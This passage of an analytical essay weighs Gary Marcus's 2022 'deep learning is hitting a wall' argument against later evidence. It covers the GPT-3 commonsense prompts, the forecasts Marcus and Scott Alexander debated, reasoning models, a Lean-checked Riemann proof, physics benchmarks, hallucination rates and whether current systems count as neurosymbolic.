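### The cranberry-juice prompt

One of the six GPT-3 prompts also appears in the essay, and it shows both what improved and what the critics' test could miss. In the prompt, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. In Nautilus, Marcus reported that GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." He argued that the details made the grape juice sound like poison, and that the model followed the pattern of stories about poisoning.

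Davis and Marcus ran the prompt again in June 2022, along with versions that had other things in the glass:

| Model | Added to the cranberry juice | Continuation | Tester's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 2020 | Grape juice | You drink it and die | Wrong |
| Newer GPT-3, 2022, Alexander's run | Grape juice | You take a sip to see if the taste is ruined | Right |
| Newer GPT-3, 2022, Davis and Marcus's run | Grape juice | It won't taste great but will probably be fine | Flawed |
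| Same | Bleach | You taste it and spit it out | Right |
| Same | Lubricant | The drink is too syrupy and you spit it out | Right |
| Same | Suntan lotion | No effect, unless you are allergic | Wrong |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Grape juice | (answer judged correct) | Right |

The model no longer predicted that people would die from drinking grape juice, but it now said that suntan lotion would leave the drink smelling and tasting the same. Anyone who tried only the original prompt would have seen only the first change. GPT-4 also answered the grape juice prompt correctly, but the reader who tested it did not ask about the lotion.

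### Selection and contamination

Alexander's method could detect improvement but not decline, because he tried only prompts that older models had failed. Davis and Marcus (2022) made this objection in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and reran nearly all of their own examples from 2020. They had originally run about 80 examples, most of them at two settings, for a total of 157 tests, and GPT-3 had passed 71 (45 per cent). In June 2022, the newer version passed 40 of 80 (50 per cent). In both years, another 10 per cent of the answers were flawed. Some answers had got worse. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

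A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. A model that passed half of all prompts at random and never improved would still pass about three of any six that it had failed before. Davis and Marcus got three successes, one flawed answer and two failures on Alexander's six prompts, which is hardly better. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is therefore weak evidence of progress.

Their tally probably understates the progress, though, because they marked strictly. An otherwise sensible answer about cold tomato soup failed because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork, and that failure counted as much as an answer in which someone died from drinking grape juice. They acknowledged that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler.

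Chance can't plausibly explain GPT-4's fifteen out of fifteen, because a model with an even chance of passing each prompt would pass them all about once in 33,000 attempts. But contamination of the training data might explain it, since Marcus's examples were well known by 2023. He had raised this possibility in 2022 in his first reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added specific examples.

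Alexander had checked each GPT-3 answer against a conceptually similar example and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's prompts by hand. In the discussion of the GPT-4 test, someone reworded a couple of the prompts and found that the model did just as well. Another participant argued that Marcus's articles would be a strange way to learn the right answers, because they print the wrong ones. That is a reasonable point, although Alexander's post had also printed several right answers. The reworded prompts make it less likely that GPT-4 had simply memorised the answers, but a proper test would have needed many new examples of each kind.

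### Single examples and classes of problem

Marcus conceded that later models had fixed some of his examples, and that the chance of a correct answer to any given one had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But his main defence, which does not depend on contamination, was that the general problems remained. The 2020 article had sorted these into six classes: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

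He gave a new example from biology. In 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 better at some standard problems. Davis tried the phrase with a question about when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow must be born and that this takes nine months. A year later, GPT-4 made a related mistake with Arkoudas's question about Mable's death.

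The classes of failure did outlive the single examples, as Marcus had said, but that doesn't show that the failures stayed equally common. GPT-4 also scored higher than GPT-3.5 on broad tests of common sense, which is hard to explain as the repair of a few famous prompts. In a second post that June, Alexander imagined a perfect test containing every reasoning problem one might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20 per cent and GPT-3 got 40, he asked, why should some later model not reach 100? Marcus answered that more text gives a model better word patterns but no genuine understanding of the world, so it will keep failing somewhere.

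Alexander doubted that the distinction was so sharp. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, and asked whether she lacked a model of the world too. Marcus replied that human weaknesses are a poor standard for general intelligence. People are bad at arithmetic, he said, but nobody should claim success for building a machine that makes arithmetic errors.

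Alexander argued that if language models lack some essential ability, Marcus's examples had not identified it, because the next model kept getting them right. He never claimed that this pattern proved Marcus wrong. In *My Bet* he compared the situation to ELIZA, an early chatbot that could not tell where it was in a conversation. If someone said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long exchange, ELIZA would say "Hello" back and start again. A programmer could fix that within a year, but a critic could still fairly say that ELIZA had nothing like human intelligence.

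### Alexander's forecasts

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. GPT-4's errors therefore could not show which of them was right, and Alexander proposed five forecasts that might. In the last three, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as flexible as a person:

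| Forecast, June 2022 | Alexander's probability | Marcus's response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model will be significantly better than the best of mid-2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Called "deep learning based" too vague |
| The first widely accepted AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Called "descendant" too loose |
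| It will also need no shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Took the bet |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Took the bet |

GPT-4 very probably fulfilled the first forecast in nine months. In March 2023, Marcus, in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, called GPT-4 "clearly better" than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, though only quantitatively. The forecast required a significant improvement, not a qualitative one, and a year later he acknowledged "immense progress". But Marcus had agreed with this forecast in advance, so its success can't refute him. He and Alexander disagreed about the last two forecasts, which neither release could settle because both depend on how someone eventually builds AGI.

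Alexander later set a tougher test for judging the models' failures. He gave a 30 per cent chance that Marcus could still find three fairly normal situations in which the most advanced models made ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make, and made them more than half the time. This test excludes an absurd answer that a model gives once and never repeats.

### Moving goalposts

Many critics thought Marcus was moving the goalposts by repeatedly offering new examples. *Bulls vs Bears*, another issue of AGI Friday from February 2025, wished that he would "commit to a line in the sand" beyond which he would admit error. Otherwise, it joked, he would keep moving the goalposts until sentient robots carried him away. It also wrongly said he had predicted that GPT-4 would never come. In December 2022, he had guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow people's minds.

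Marcus found new faults quickly, which did fit Alexander's cycle. Within days of GPT-4's release, he complained that it could not understand the word "third". In one test, a user asked it for the third letter of the third word of a sentence containing the word "third". GPT-4 chose "third" as the third word, but the correct word was "the". Other users blamed the way language models process text, in chunks rather than letter by letter, and thought the error was weak evidence about reasoning.

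In 2022 Marcus had denied changing his standards, saying that "the overall goalposts have remained the same" since *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. He also set specific tests that year, offering Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk would win if an AI could do at least three of five tasks that Marcus listed. Marcus also promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a future "GPT-10", bigger than GPT-3 but otherwise unchanged, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

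Those conditions test whether scaling can produce general intelligence. The essay had also claimed that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Marcus set no comparably specific test for that claim. Alexander noticed a similar gap in January 2025, when Marcus made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Alexander wrote that Marcus's public statements made modern AI sound like mostly hype, but the bet was about whether AI would make a Nobel-calibre discovery or write Pulitzer-quality books by 2027. An AI that made the discovery but did not write the books would far exceed most optimists' expectations, and Marcus might still win the bet.

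## Have reasoning and factual accuracy stayed unsolved since GPT-4?

### Marcus's changing summary of the essay

Marcus still defends the essay, but his account of what it claimed has become narrower. On its second anniversary, in March 2024, he went through it almost line by line, marked most of its statements "still true" or "pending", and judged it "right on the money". He wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had not solved any of the problems he had described. In early 2025, he called the essay "bang on" in most respects in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. AI companies had begun to improve their models by giving them more time to work on each question, and he took the need for a new technique as confirmation that the old one was not enough. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system might work if it were like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches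 the web and writes reports.

In November 2023 Marcus summed up the essay in six points, including that hallucinations were not going away and that factuality was unlikely to be solved soon. In May 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote on X that people misremembered the essay. He said it had argued that pure scaling of language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. On that reading, he called its substance "100% correct". This version is easier to defend because developers have changed their methods so much that few new models test pure scaling. But Marcus also wrote in 2022 that progress on reasoning and truthfulness was faltering, and newer models do test that claim.

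### What reasoning models added

Unlike an ordinary language model, a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Human-feedback training, by contrast, rewards answers that people like. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) dates this change to OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and credits the change with AI's rapid progress in technical fields.

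In 2025 researchers at Apple published evidence that these models still could not reason reliably. One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven discs and 255 for eight. Marcus reported in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Anthropic's model Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 per cent of the time and the eight-disc one almost never. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better, and giving the models the solution method did not help.

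Random slips probably don't explain this. If they were the only problem, a model that finished 127 moves 80 per cent of the time would still finish 255 moves about 64 per cent of the time. The result therefore fits Marcus's old argument that neural networks break down on cases unlike their training examples. He admitted one weakness in it, that many people also fail with eight discs, but, as in his exchange with Scott Alexander, he did not accept human failings as an excuse. The Apple team had also stopped the models from writing code. Another group let them write code and got much better results, which Marcus counted as evidence for hybrids.

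Marcus found more support in a 2026 Tufts University study, which he described in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The researchers gave a version of the puzzle to models that control robots. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen in training, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural models never did. But the researchers had built the hybrid for this one purpose, as Marcus acknowledged. Results from robot controllers are also weak evidence of what the leading language models can do.

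### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

GPT-4 got the wrong answer when it multiplied 1,405 by 1,421. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

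Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to how people were interpreting it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof was 250,000 pages long and had yielded no new techniques that he had heard of. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds, if not thousands, of people had written for Lean over several years. Biology and business have no comparable library. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

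The human guidance matters to whether AI can replace mathematicians. It matters less to whether Claude can reason, because choosing an approach does not supply the millions of steps needed to carry it out. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By October, AI agents had solved other important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in some cases the people prompting them had no formal mathematical expertise. A shorter version of Alpöge's proof, with only 76,000 lines, appeared three days after Marcus's post.

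His point about Lean is stronger. Lean can reject a bad step, so Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way without invalidating the proof. The proof shows that Claude can find very long chains of valid reasoning when Lean catches its errors, but not how often Claude would go wrong without that check.

### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

A test published in October 2026 covers a field without such a checker. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, who could typically solve one in their own area in about a day or less. One problem concerns how information escapes from a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats the five-dimensional case, so a solver would normally find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. The AI agents got no hints. They could write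 and run code throughout, and each attempted the set once with web search and once without:

| Model | Software that ran it | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

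The team first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked them, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no model solved. It required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it.

Some of the weaker models' errors are the kind Marcus describes. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while the two strongest models made the necessary adjustment. The results weaken the comparison with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model running in ordinary consumer software, and the problems ranged from fluid flow to particle physics.

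Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. They graded only the final numbers, so a solution with a faulty argument could still be marked correct. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, and the team could not rule out that answers had leaked that way. In their experience, agents were still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier related problem when the original was too hard, and none had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

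Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found weaker performance in the same month with *PHYRD*, a test that marks answers part by part. They asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theory's assumptions changed. On the altered problems, the models completed between 19 and 74 per cent without outside help. Tools raised the number for four of the five, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. Low physics scores call for some caution because Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade the leading benchmarks and found that the evaluations were broken and the models were close to the maximum score.

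The best models can now reason well on hard, clearly stated technical problems, including new ones. Marcus can still argue that their reasoning is unreliable on open-ended work, where there is less evidence either way. That claim is much narrower than the one he made in 2022, when his examples included an everyday question about grape juice.

### How often models guess

Factual accuracy has improved less evenly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to separate what a model knows from whether it admits what it doesn't know. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, encourages companies to build models that attempt every question.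 The firm defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of what the model states is false.

In October and November 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4 to 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11. The firm also reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

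Much of this difference comes from how readily each model declines to answer. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on which Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, while Opus got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Opus would therefore have misled someone relying on its answers more than three times as often, despite getting more questions right. A model can also get a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, first with a rate of 1 per cent, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

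Marcus was right that hallucinations would last. They are still common in some of the most capable models, at least on questions chosen to be hard. But other models now have low rates, which counts against the idea that language models can't help making things up. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 per cent of these questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 88 per cent of the rest. A year later, two Google models had reduced that second figure to 11 per cent or less. The questions had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

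Better reasoning does not seem to produce this restraint. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest of these four rates, is a successor to the model that solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. A model can often check a calculation by doing it another way, but it cannot work out an obscure date that it never learned. It has to recognise the gap and report it, and developers have to reward it for doing so.

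### Are the new systems neurosymbolic?

Marcus's broader reply is that the progress came from the neurosymbolic hybrids he had recommended. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted as neurosymbolic any language model that uses a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns the results. He pointed to a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 showing that such tools dramatically raised the model's score on a hard exam, while further training brought ever smaller gains. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to his examples. Leaked source code had revealed a 3,167-line component consisting mostly of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

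This is mostly consistent with Marcus's 2022 essay, although critics call it a redefinition. The essay's example was AlphaGo, whose search program explores the moves that a neural network suggests. Claude Code also has a conventional program that repeatedly calls a neural network. Lean plays a similar part in the Riemann proof, as the symbolic system that tests what the network proposes. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, considers both AlphaGo and a language model with a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic.

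Marcus does stretch the term "neurosymbolic" elsewhere. He counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used fixed rules to mark some of its answers during training. AlphaGo still uses search when it plays, but R1 doesn't use the marking rules after training, when only a neural network remains. Marcus also suspected that GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because its guardrails probably included symbolic filters. If such filters make a system a hybrid, the hallucinations he blamed on deep learning in 2023 also came from a hybrid.

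Another objection is that the idea of neural networks using outside symbols came from Marcus's opponents. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and three colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, suggested that people do long multiplication by writing symbols on paper and reacting to what they have written. The brain only has to recognise simple patterns, and the paper holds the rest. A language model with a code interpreter fits that description fairly well. But Hinton later became a fierce critic of hybrids. Scientific American reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still thinks that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The usefulness of mathlib, which people wrote by hand, is evidence against Sutton's view, at least in mathematics.

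The new systems do much worse by the standard Marcus set in December 2022, when he wrote that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". A world model here is an explicit record of what exists and how it behaves, which a program can consult and update. The core of the new systems is still a large language model, and the code interpreter is an accessory. Marcus has largely accepted this. In 2025 he wrote that AGI would need far more integration than "a mere bolt-on", and in 2026 he called neurosymbolic AI only the starting point. In the same 2022 post, he also predicted a shift from scaling language models to integrating them with a wide range of other techniques, and that prediction describes the agents of 2026 much better.

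The symbolic parts also probably don't explain most of the improvement. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems and DeepSeek's model solved 27, both running in Codex with the same tools. Opus 5.5 solved 46 and GLM 5.3 solved 21, both running in Claude Code. Since each pair used the same symbolic software, the gaps of 22 and 25 problems must come mainly from the neural networks, though the DeepSeek and GLM models might have done better in other software. Every agent had tools, so the test can't show how well the best networks would have done without them.

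### More computing power or better methods?

On pure scaling, Marcus now has support from one of the people he was arguing against, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the growth of models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. If that estimate is right, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's training computation, whereas GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

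Developers could not have got from GPT-4 to these models just by adding so little computing power. But better algorithms need not be symbolic, and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is itself deep learning. Kaplan also wrote that computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods.

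In Lovely's account, progress could continue while scaling slowed because any one technique tends to follow an S-curve, with slow gains at first, then rapid ones, then a plateau. If researchers keep finding new techniques before the old ones level off, overall progress continues. He counts three times that commentators announced a wall: Marcus's essay in 2022, reports of disappointing larger models in late 2024, and the release of GPT-5 in 2025. The second came at about the time reasoning models were taking over.

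Lovely mainly compares AI progress to Moore's law, which Marcus had used in the essay as a warning about scaling laws. Lovely points out that chip-makers kept the trend going through repeated physical limits by changing their methods. He accepts that Moore's law has since slowed and that AI progress can't continue forever. Nothing guarantees that researchers will keep finding new techniques in time, as his argument requires, but they did from 2022 to 2026.
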